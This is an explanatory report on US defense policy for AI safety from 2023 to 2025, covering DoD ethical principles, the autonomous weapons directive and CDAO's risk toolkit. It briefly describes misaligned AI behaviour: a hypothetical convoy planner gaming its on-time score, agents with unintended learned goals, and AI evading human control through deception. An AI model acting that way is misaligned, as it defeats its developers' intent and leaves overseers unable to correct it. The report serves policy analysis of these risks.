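# AI safety as reliability and assurance in US defense policy, 2023–2025

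## What the Defense Department and alignment researchers each mean by safe AI

In US defense policy, "safe AI" usually means a system that works reliably under specified conditions, so that commanders can trust and use it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, usually mean that people can be confident a capable system will not pursue goals nobody chose. Both groups use many of the same terms, including "testing," "risk" and "human control." The difference in meaning came to matter in practice between 2023 and 2025, when the Defense Department began buying general-purpose AI models from companies whose own researchers had raised concerns about alignment.

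### Safety as the control of hazards

The Defense Department's meaning of safe AI comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that developed around aircraft, missiles and munitions. Its basic text is the department's *System Safety* (2012), a standard engineers know as MIL-STD-882E. The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), amends the 2012 text.

The 2012 wording defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a condition that could lead to such harm, and a mishap is an unintended event that causes it. Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability.

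Engineers first list the hazards of a system in its intended use and surroundings. They grade each one for severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and for probability, from frequent to improbable, which means roughly less than one chance in a million. A matrix combines the two grades into a risk level. A hazard that could kill someone is high risk if it will probably occur at some point in an item's life, and medium risk if it is improbable. The engineers then try to eliminate the hazard by changing the design. Where they can't, they alter the design to reduce the risk, add protective devices, add warnings and, as a last resort, rely on training and procedures. An official with the proper authority must accept any remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it.

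The Defense Department classes a single death or a loss of $10 million as "catastrophic", while alignment researchers reserve the word for harm on a very large scale or for a system that escapes human control.

System safety is also broader than reliability, which means performing the intended function under stated conditions at a known failure rate. A bomb fuze that works every time is reliable, but it is still unsafe if stray radio energy can set it off in storage.

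Software fits this scheme badly. The standard says that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. The Department of Defense therefore grades software by how much control it has over dangerous hardware and how bad the resulting mishap could be. If software acts on its own, with no chance for anyone to step in, and a failure could kill, the program office must analyze its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. A program that skips this work must record the risk as high, and its manager then either pays for the work or seeks formal acceptance of the risk. The department thus uses the amount of scrutiny in place of a calculated failure rate, which machine learning has made even harder to determine.

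### Safety as the right goal

Suppose a model that identifies military trucks in drone video finds 98 of every 100 in desert footage, but labels a farm truck on a snowy road as a missile launcher. This could get people killed, but it is a familiar kind of failure, in which the model does the right task badly. Engineers can count such errors and trace them, perhaps to a shortage of winter images in the training data. They can retrain the model or forbid its use in snow.

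Suppose a planning agent schedules supply convoys, and its developers score it on the share of convoys that arrive on time. A plan that cancels every convoy through dangerous territory scores close to 100 percent, but the units at the end of those roads run out of ammunition. The software has no bug in the ordinary sense, but the score doesn't measure what the developers wanted. A stronger planner makes this worse because it will find more such plans, including ones the developers would never have thought to rule out.

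Alignment researchers call this specification gaming. They also worry about a less visible problem, in which the score measures the right thing but training leaves the agent with some other goal that happens to produce good scores in the situations its developers tried. Both are forms of misalignment, which means that a system pursues goals or acts on dispositions that its developers and users did not intend. In a scheduling tool, the result is a logistics failure. Catastrophic misalignment would require a system capable enough to do harm on a very large scale or to escape human control, and researchers disagree about how likely that is.

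### Testing, verification, validation and assurance

Defense engineers use established terms when deciding whether to trust a system. One is test and evaluation, which means measuring the system's performance and judging whether it meets its requirements, before and after fielding. For the truck model, that involves running it on footage it has never processed and counting the errors.

If a system fails in any one trial with probability p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p needs enough failure-free trials to bring that chance below 5 percent, or about 3/p trials. About 3,000 trials without a failure therefore support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000, while a claim of fewer than one in a million requires about three million. Either claim covers only conditions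 like those of the trials, so it depends on the system's defined use as well as the number of trials.

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification fits the real need. The convoy planner passes verification because it maximizes the quantity in its specification, but it fails validation because that quantity was a poor stand-in for supplying troops. Defense engineering thus already covers part of the alignment problem. It is much harder to catch an agent whose learned goal departs from the intended one only outside the test conditions, because the arithmetic holds only if trials are a fair sample of later behavior.

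Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system for a defined use. It includes test results, design analysis, records of the training data, limits on where the system may operate, and the reasoning that connects these to a claim such as "safe enough for desert reconnaissance."

The Defense Department also values assurance as a way to field AI faster. In *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit*, Drew Brooks, the department's lead scientist for responsible-AI tools, presented assurance as a way of "sustaining our tactical edge." "Responsible AI" is the department's name for putting its AI ethical principles into practice so that systems can be trusted. Brooks argued that operators who trust their equipment can attend to the mission, and that a clear assurance process removes barriers to adoption. His slides show how his office justified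 its own work to a military audience, but not whether programs with more assurance reached the field sooner.

### The five principles of 2020

The principles came from the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the secretary of defense. It spent 15 months on them, consulting AI experts, officials and the public, and published its recommendations in October 2019. The department adopted a revised version in February 2020. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020), they amount to the following:

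- **Responsible.** Personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- **Equitable.** The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable.** The relevant personnel understand the technology and how it operates, with the help of methods, data sources and documentation they can audit.
- **Reliable.** AI capabilities have explicit, well-defined uses, and their safety, security and effectiveness are subject to testing and assurance within those uses, throughout their life cycles.
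- **Governable.** AI capabilities fulfill their intended functions, and the department can detect and avoid unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behavior.

The Defense Department's "Reliable" principle follows the system safety approach, treating safety as something to test, always within a defined use. This is sensible for the truck model, whose use is easy to state. It is awkward for a general-purpose language model, because the same office might use it to summarize reports and write code, and each new use would need its own definition and evidence.

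The department also changed the wording of the principles before adopting them. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* had asked for assurance of "safety, security, and robustness." The department replaced robustness, the capacity to hold up under unfamiliar or hostile conditions, with effectiveness, and gave no reason in its announcement. It may have meant little by the change, but effectiveness concerns whether a system does its job and doesn't specifically address what happens when conditions change.

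The board acknowledged that even the narrower task would be hard. It wrote that traditional testing and verification are insufficient for systems that keep learning after deployment, partly because their domain of use is hard to define. A predictive system may have no known right answers to compare its outputs with. When several AI systems interact, adequate testing "may in fact be impossible," because there are too many possible situations. The board also listed "mis-specifying a goal or value-function," the convoy planner's fault, among the reliability problems that testers should look for.

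"Governable" comes closer to the alignment concern because it addresses the possibility that a fielded system may do something unintended. The board worried mainly that AI systems on opposing sides might escalate a conflict by reacting to each other faster than commanders could find a way to back down. It pointed to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices hit preset thresholds, as a model for limiting the damage. Its draft therefore named "escalatory" behavior and allowed for automated as well as human shutdown, but the adopted text left out both details.

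In a footnote, the board declined to insist on AI systems that people can disable completely, reasoning that some existing weapons cannot be recalled after a certain point and that a higher bar for AI could constrain the department. But it added that concerns about AI systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable," and gave these concerns as a reason for the principle's wording. It also cited two alignment papers from 2016, one by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on safely interruptible agents, which deals with how a learning system can keep performing well when operators interrupt it, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had helped set the field's agenda.

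The people who drafted the Pentagon's principles knew of the alignment worry and thought it reasonable. They turned it into a requirement to detect bad behavior and stop it, which helps if someone notices in time and the shutdown works. The requirement does not specify how developers would find out, before fielding a system, that it had acquired the wrong goal.

### The institutions and the dates

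The Defense Department, the largest actor in this history, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, though most of the documents discussed here use the older name. It gave the job of coordinating its ethical principles for AI to its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), according to JAIC's *A Closer Look*. In 2022 it merged JAIC with its data and digital-service offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which writes policy, builds tools and trains staff. CDAO's *Responsible AI* includes a pledge that the department will not develop or deploy AI unless it is "aligned with" the ethical principles. "Aligned" there means compliant with a policy and does not refer to the goals a system has learned.

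The National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defense policy, coordinates rules that bind several agencies. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department that writes measurement standards.

| Date | Event |
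|---|---|
| January 2023 | The Defense Department reissues its directive on autonomy in weapons |
| August 2023 | The department sets up Task Force Lima to study generative AI |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| November 2023 | CDAO releases its Responsible AI Toolkit; the Commerce Department announces AISI |
| October 2024 | Biden issues a National Security Memorandum on AI, with a definition of AI safety wider than reliability |
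| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| June 2025 | AISI becomes CAISI |
| July 2025 | CDAO announces contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI |
| September 2025 | The department takes the additional name Department of War |
| Early 2026 | The department and Anthropic clash over the company's limits on military use |

Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), used both meanings of safety. It began with the engineering sense, calling for evaluations to help ensure that AI systems "function as intended" and resist misuse. It later defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, and gave three examples of such a risk. The first two were helping non-experts make weapons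 of mass destruction and enabling powerful cyberattacks. The third was an alignment concern, that a model might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation."

Companies building such models had to tell the government how they planned to train them, how they would protect the finished model and what red-teaming had found. Red-teaming is structured testing to find flaws, often by people playing the adversary. Until NIST wrote its guidance, the red-teaming results had to include any tests the company had run on whether a model could replicate itself. An interim threshold limited the reporting requirement mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

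Biden also told NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming, with an exception for AI in national security systems, meaning government information systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons or similar functions. The exception was narrow, since companies still had to report on powerful models whoever their customers were. But it meant the civilian guidelines did not cover how the military should test those models once they were part of a weapon or a command network.

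The Trump administration's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked the order on January 20, 2025, Trump's first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden issued it. It also directed the national security adviser to review every Biden-era national security memorandum within 45 days. A further order, which the Federal Register (2025) published on January 31, directed officials to review all policies and other actions taken under the revoked order. The revocation did not rescind the 2020 principles, which the department had adopted on its own authority during Trump's first term.

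## The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons

The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, approved a revised version in January 2023. The revised directive reprints the 2020 ethical principles and ties them to a review that some weapons must pass before the military can build or use them. In a department release, Hicks said the update would help the country lead in safety as well as in new systems. The White House's 2024 framework for AI in national security defers to the directive on weapons.

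### Autonomy, failure and human judgment

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone activates it, can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator." Systems that an operator supervises and can override also count. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not, so a missile sent to attack any tank of that model selects its own targets.

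These definitions don't depend on AI. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes an official who expected that some autonomous weapons would not use it. The directive doesn't apply to mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or any autonomous system that isn't a weapon. It would not cover a convoy-planning agent, even if the agent's goals were badly specified.

The directive defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as intended or designed. Possible causes include coding errors, operator mistakes, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The main outcome to prevent is an "unintended engagement," the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Both definitions depend on what the people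 in charge intended, so a weapon that destroys only what its commander intended to target has not failed, even if the commander chose badly.

The 2023 text also clarifies that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives." Designers need not seek the lowest possible risk by building a weapon that never fires. This is the system safety approach of grading and accepting risk.

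The directive's best-known rule is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." In 2021 even an Army colonel working on drone defense misread it, saying that department policy required a human to authorize each engagement. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, rejected that reading in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The directive does not define "appropriate," and a commander might exercise judgment entirely before launch by choosing the place, the time and the kind of target.

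### A loitering munition under review

Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition, a small drone that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. A soldier would send it to a square ten kilometers on a side, where its onboard classifier would search for one model of missile launcher for up to 40 minutes. If it found one, the munition would attack without a person approving the strike.

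The program office first has to decide whether the weapon needs senior review. The hazard at this step is that a weapon could start choosing targets without any senior official having examined it. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously
- operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed platforms by attacking materiel, such as incoming missiles, in urgent or saturation attacks
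- operator-supervised systems that attack materiel to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- systems that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel

The munition fits none of these, because it attacks with explosives and the operator picks only a class of target.

The office could avoid the review by changing the munition's intended use. If the munition sends its operator a picture and waits for approval, and has no mode in which it is meant to attack alone, it is semi-autonomous, even though its classifier might be identical to the autonomous version's. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observed that the military fields some weapons capable of autonomous action as semi-autonomous based on doctrine alone. The safeguard in such cases is training and procedure, which the department's own system safety standard treats as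 a last resort.

If the Army keeps the autonomous mode, the munition needs approval before formal development from the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and CDAO staff supports them. The officials check that the design limits each engagement in time and area, to reduce the risk of the drone leaving its square or attacking after friendly troops have moved in. If the drone can't finish within those limits, it must break off or seek operator input. The officials also examine how the targeting logic handles non-targets, since a civilian tanker truck may look like a launcher from above. Anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures address the risk of an enemy taking over the drone, while ordinary system safety covers the risk of a warhead exploding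 in a soldier's hands. The officials must also see test plans and a preliminary legal review.

During development, the Army must test the munition in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, perhaps by building decoys. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and confirm that the AI is as robust as its design requires. They must also show that its algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data." If the munition begins mistaking snowplows for launchers, the Army should then be able to correct the error before firing many more.

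The directive requires testing to a standard "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement but sets no maximum failure rate, so the people running and reviewing the program must choose one. Even showing that fewer than one engagement in 1,000 goes wrong would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and every full live trial destroys a drone. A real program would probably rely heavily on simulation, and its claim would then depend on how closely the simulated trucks and launchers resembled real ones.

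Senior officials review the results in a second review before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research under secretary. Soldiers must have demonstrated that they can use the weapon with appropriate judgment, and the controls must include clear procedures for switching it off. These checks address the risk that a crew will launch a weapon it doesn't understand. The officials also verify that someone will monitor for changes in the environment, data or use that could cause failures, and that the legal review is complete.

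The duties continue after the munition enters service. Testers must check that software updates have not weakened critical safety features. If the Army later wants to use the munition against a different target or in cities, and the change goes substantially beyond what the officials approved, the munition must go through review again so that the Army does not rely on old evidence for a new use.

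In cases of "urgent military need," the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any one of four senior officials.

### Losing control in the 2012 and 2023 texts

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had the same basic structure, but several changes of wording affect what the directive requires.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of testing and training | "Will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | "Will provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
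| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other constraints |
| Control of the system | Minimize failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system" | Minimize failures and resist interference by unauthorized parties |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No separate rule |
| Waivers | Cannot cover the legal review | No stated exception for the legal review |

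Replacing "ensure" with "sufficient confidence" brought the directive closer to the language of assurance. The new wording is also more realistic, since no test program can guarantee how a weapon will behave. The change to waivers may matter less than it appears, because a separate paragraph still requires the military services to conduct legal reviews.

The 2012 directive uses the phrase "loss of control" eleven times. Three of these uses, including both in the main policy section, add "to unauthorized parties," meaning that an enemy or hacker takes over the weapon. The other eight are probably abbreviations of the longer phrase, because the passage on testing refers back to the policy section. The 2023 directive drops "loss of control" and refers instead to unauthorized parties interfering with the system.

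Alignment researchers use "loss of control" for a different situation, in which a capable system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. This can happen without an intruder. Read literally, the directive's eight unqualified uses of the phrase could cover this situation, but they could also cover a drone with a broken radio. Nothing in the text suggests that the drafters were thinking of learned goals.

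The 2023 directive still covers some consequences of misalignment. If the munition had learned to attack anything with a launcher's heat signature because that scored well in training, the resulting strike on a bakery truck would be an unintended engagement, and reviewers would treat it as a failure whatever its cause. The 2023 text also widened the search for emergent behavior by dropping the 2012 text's explanation that such behavior results from complex operational environments. But the directive has no separate test for the goal a system has learned, so reviewers depend on the behavior appearing during trials or on operators catching it later.

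### The same standards abroad

Three weeks after the directive took effect, the State Department introduced a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it revised in November 2023. The declaration calls on endorsing states to test military AI rigorously within well-defined uses and throughout its life cycle, in terms close to those of the Defense Department's "Reliable" principle. It also calls on them to check that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that continue learning. Like the "Governable" principle, it says that states should be able to detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

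Unlike the directive, the declaration covers military decision-support software as well as weapons. By late November 2024 the State Department listed 58 endorsing states, not including China or Russia. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspection system, so each government judges its own compliance.

### Objections and replies

Critics of the 2023 directive objected first to how much it permits. Experts in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) read it as a clearer route to approval, with no ban on developing or deploying lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review 2023 US Policy Autonomy Weapons Systems* (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s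 update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* that one aim was clarity, so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand the directive in the same way. This is a fair defense of the drafting, but it doesn't address the argument that some of these weapons should be prohibited.

Horowitz also defended the exclusion of cyber systems, telling reporters that other policies already governed them and that the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement at the time (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

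Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the review works. Human Rights Watch cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When Human Rights Watch published its own report, the department had still not clarified the record, and an official had told a civil-society briefing that he couldn't comment on individual weapons. Secrecy may be justified for a particular weapon, but it leaves the public with almost no evidence of how officials apply the detailed review procedure.

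More recently, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten military AI projects, including targeting and surveillance tools. Three of the officials did not know whether their projects would have continuous monitoring after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The answers don't show a breach of the directive, because some projects were at an early stage and the survey concerned a separate set of responsible-AI tenets, but they do suggest that monitoring is easy to leave until late.

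Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 questioned whether human approval still means much when AI speeds up targeting. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said in Defense News' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." A person supervising several systems may not have the time or information to reject a bad recommendation. This is a particular problem for the semi-autonomous version of the munition, because the operator's approval exempts it from senior review.

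After Bloomberg obtained a revised targeting doctrine from April 2026, a Pentagon official said in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. But Directive 3000.09 requires neither practice, and the new doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them.

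### The revision ordered in 2026

The 2023 text was still the latest version in June 2026, when President Trump ordered a rewrite, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required annual reviews afterward. The 2012 version had needed renewal or recertification within five years. The White House wants the update to promote AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities." That phrase could refer to how a system behaves or to limits its vendor places on military users.

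Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger US troops and allies. He asked what would offset the risk if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

No replacement for the 2023 directive appears to have become public by the deadline, and Defense News still described the directive as current policy on September 16. However, the department could have revised it privately, as it did the targeting doctrine in April.

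There is also no publicly known waiver. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, records that Congress enacted a provision on notification of waivers under the directive. The provision does not show that the deputy secretary had granted one.

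## The Responsible AI Toolkit and defense testing

The 2020 ethical principles are too general for a program office to check its work against. In June 2022 Kathleen Hicks signed the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, a plan with 64 lines of effort for turning the principles into tools, training and procedures. Its six tenets, as Brooks summarized them, cover governance, warfighter trust, the product life cycle, requirements validation, cooperation at home and abroad, and the workforce.

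CDAO released one of the plan's main products, the Responsible AI Toolkit, on a public website in November 2023. The announcement, CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), describes a "voluntary process" for finding and tracking problems in AI projects. The site combined a long set of questions with a database of more than 70 tools to help teams answer them. Most of the tools were open-source products from outside the department, and CDAO warned that listing a tool was not an endorsement.

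### SHIELD, gates and roles

The questions make up an assessment named SHIELD. The user guide, CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, divides it into six activities:

- Set foundations: identify the laws, policies, risks and opportunities that apply to the project.
- Hone operationalizations: turn each of these into something the team can measure.
- Improve and innovate: reduce the risks and look for ways to exceed the minimum requirements.
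- Evaluate status: test how far the system meets its benchmarks.
- Log for traceability: check the records and share lessons with other projects.
- Detect via continuous monitoring: watch the fielded system for declining performance.

Statements of concern connect the six activities. Each is a sentence or two about a risk, or sometimes an opportunity, with an estimate of its likelihood and impact. The team writes these statements early, proposes a fix and a measurement for each, and updates them for as long as the system is in use.

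CDAO marks the most important questions as "gates." Teams should deal with them before moving to the next stage, but each project decides what counts as passing. Brooks described gates as "recommended considerations." A gate therefore can't stop a project the way senior review can stop an autonomous weapon.

Each question also has a chart showing who does the work, who gives final approval, and who supports it, advises on it or needs to know the result. The roles range from mission commander to data steward. One person may hold several roles, which is practical for a small team but can leave developers approving their own tests.

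### A drone-video classifier, stage by stage

CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* arranges the SHIELD questions into seven stages. This table uses the earlier example of a model that finds military trucks in drone video, which works well over desert but mistakes a farm truck in snow for a missile launcher. The questions and evidence follow CDAO's, but the decisions are hypothetical.

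| Stage | Main questions | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Which laws apply? Who is accountable for the risks? What are the limits of use? | A written use case, a list of applicable rules, lessons from similar projects | Proceed, for daytime desert footage only, with an analyst checking every alert |
| Ideation | What could go wrong, how badly and how probably? | Risk scores, statements of concern, proposed fixes | Track the risk that the model will label civilian trucks as launchers in unfamiliar conditions |
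| Assessment | Which errors matter most? Does the data resemble the place of use? Does the task need AI? | Error measures with pass and fail levels, records of data sources and labeling | Keep the desert limit, because the data contains almost no snow |
| Development or acquisition | Does the contract secure the documents, rights and data access the government needs? | Contract terms | Reject a proprietary data format that would tie retraining to one vendor |
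| Testing | Does the system withstand odd images, deception, changing data and human error? | Tests of each component and of the whole system, red-team results | Send the model back for more training after painted decoys fool it, then approve it for desert use |
| Integration and deployment | Does it work on the real hardware? Do analysts understand its errors? | Operational tests, training results, a working system for reporting incidents | Field it with one unit |
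| Use | Have the task, the data or the surroundings changed? | Monitoring records, incident reports, updated concerns | Switch it off when the unit moves to snowy mountains, and return to assessment |

The team would probably find the snow problem during the assessment stage, before any testing. CDAO asks whether the collectors undersampled some classes, whether the data represents the conditions of use and whether it is out of date. The team must also decide which kind of error to minimize, since missing a real launcher could get soldiers killed and a false alarm could get a farmer killed. Making the classifier less sensitive usually reduces false alarms but increases misses. CDAO requires neither a particular balance between the two nor a maximum error rate.

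Later stages cover failures that can occur even when the average score is good. CDAO asks whether the team has tested for data tampering as well as ordinary changes in the data. It then asks for a test on the hardware that operators will use and a way for them to report failures. The user guide suggests adding software that estimates when an object detector is unreliable, for example by flagging images unlike its training data. If an image shows a snowy road, such a warning might lead the analyst to distrust the launcher label.

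The toolkit also addresses unplanned behavior. One sample concern in CDAO's *Examples of Statements of Concern* is that "new behaviors in the AI capability will emerge after deployment." The document recommends using detection software, assigning people to watch for such behavior, and assessing the risk of each instance. CDAO also asks for procedures to deactivate or roll back a system that behaves in unintended ways. Like the "Governable" principle, these measures help only after a problem becomes visible.

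### Scoring risk with DAGR

CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk* (DAGR) gives teams a method for scoring the risks they identify. Assessors sort risks into six categories: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. They address data problems first, then infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and the model's operation. This order suits the truck model, whose main fault is in its training images, better than the convoy planner, whose score would reward canceling dangerous deliveries even if its data were perfect.

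For each risk, the assessors choose one of four consequence levels, from minor to extreme, and one of four probability levels. "Very unlikely" means up to about 20 percent, "unlikely" up to 50, "likely" up to 80, and "very likely" anything higher. They use a matrix to turn the two ratings into a score, choose a response such as avoiding or reducing the risk, and then score the risk that remains.

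Suppose the truck team judges that a dangerous false alarm in snow is likely and that its consequence would be extreme, which gives a score of 12. The team then forbids use in snow, adds the warning software, and judges the event very unlikely. The consequence is still extreme, but the score drops to 4. CDAO uses the same drop from 12 to 4 in its worked example.

Assessors can also use DAGR to account for risk that one system passes to another. In CDAO's example, one system has a remaining social-risk total of 7 and a second system depends on it with a strength of 30 percent, so assessors add 2.1 to the second system's total. If a tool that ranked targets used the truck model's output, this step would remind the tool's developers that the model's mistakes also affect their tool. But the percentage is a judgment, and the guide provides no test for choosing it.

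DAGR's probability bands are much wider than those in the department's system safety standard. Cutting a risk's probability from 20 percent to one in a million leaves its DAGR score unchanged. CDAO proposes, as an example of acceptable limits, that each risk score below 6, the risks under each heading total less than 30, and no risk of harm to people or the environment remain. Seven independent risks of an extreme setback under one heading, each with a 20 percent chance, would score 4 each and total 28. They would meet both numerical limits, although the chance of at least one setback is 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79 percent.

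CDAO did not intend these limits as a standard. It leaves acceptable thresholds to the decision maker, advises teams to escalate a system that misses them, and states that DAGR's questions are not "go/no-go criteria." The scores are most useful for prompting debate about which risks deserve attention, and are weak evidence that a system is safe enough to field.

### Winning because of values

CDAO used the names SHIELD and DAGR to help make its case to military readers. In its *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary*, CDAO explained that DAGR symbolizes its answer to the common objection that responsible AI gets in the way of fighting. CDAO argued that trust in AI would instead bring "more fight" to the department's tactical edge.

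Matthew Johnson, then acting chief of responsible AI at CDAO, and Michael Hanna, a naval intelligence officer, set out the argument in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (2024) as a "value proposition" for five groups. Troops and commanders would face fewer failures and fewer ethically difficult choices. The department would gain a process for clearing obstacles to adoption. Companies could trust the department to look after their technologies, and the public could trust that the department's AI reflected American values. Allies could connect their systems to American ones more easily because both were built on shared values.

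Only the benefits to troops depend directly on how a system behaves in the field. The other benefits depend largely on what people believe about the department and its systems, and a persuasive briefing can improve those beliefs without improving the systems. CDAO's preferred phrase, "justified confidence," reduces this risk somewhat because it means trust based on evidence.

Both this briefing and the later one by Brooks opened with Hicks's statement that America and China were competing to shape the century and that the United States intended to win "not in spite of our values, but because of them." The statement presents an ethical commitment as a source of national strength, and China as the rival against which Americans should measure both their technology and their restraint.

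Hicks also made this comparison in March 2024, when she said the two countries "take different approaches" to AI, with the American one reflecting "our ethics and democratic values," according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon official says US values will outcompete Beijing in AI* (2024). That October, in remarks published by the Department of Defense, she said these values "set us apart from our strategic competitors" and warned that the department could not fall behind in adopting AI. But she didn't present the competition as a reason to abandon limits. She called for adopting AI "responsibly and at speed" and said the United States was not seeking an arms race with China, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post.

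Johnson and Hanna also listed "not innovating fast enough" as a risk. This is reasonable in military planning, where a delay can leave troops with worse equipment than the enemy's. But a long test program can then reduce one risk while increasing another, and neither the briefing nor DAGR offers a way to compare the two. If officials defend safeguards mainly because they help win a competition, a later leader who thinks the safeguards slow the military down can use the same reasoning to argue for cutting them.

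### Testing guidance and evidence of use

CDAO had acknowledged the limits of testing before it released the toolkit. Its fact sheet *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022) warned that the complexity of AI "makes testing all operating conditions impossible" and that many systems would keep changing after deployment, so it recommended continued monitoring. Jane Pinelis, then CDAO's chief of AI assurance, said that different groups need different levels of assurance, arguments and evidence. For example, an analyst using the truck model needs to know when to distrust it, while the official who accepts its risks needs evidence about the whole system.

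In May 2024 CDAO issued a separate set of Test and Evaluation Strategy Frameworks. CDAO's *Resources* lists the frameworks under testing and the toolkit under responsible AI. In December 2024 CDAO added a toolkit for generative AI, which it announced in *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has since called for changes to the department's general testing policies, which cover far more than AI. GAO wanted testers to help shape acquisition strategies, users to give feedback throughout, and programs to test repeatedly as a design changes, including on "digital twins," or computer models of a particular system. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. These changes would suit machine learning, because a model can behave differently after every round of training.

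Senior officials described responsible AI as a rule for the whole department. At the toolkit's launch, Craig Martell, then head of CDAO, called responsible AI "foundational for anything that the DoD builds and ships," according to ExecutiveGov's *CDAO Introduces Toolkit for AI Ethical Compliance* (2023). Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, quoted in the toolkit's user guide, called it "the only kind of AI that we do." The guide also states, however, that the toolkit has no legal or policy authority of its own.

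The toolkit is voluntary, but the weapons reviews under Directive 3000.09 are binding and require programs to show that they have plans for following the ethical principles. CDAO offered the toolkit as one way to do so. Johnson and Hanna hoped to use these reviews as a model for similar requirements in other policies, and they planned mock reviews to refine the paperwork.

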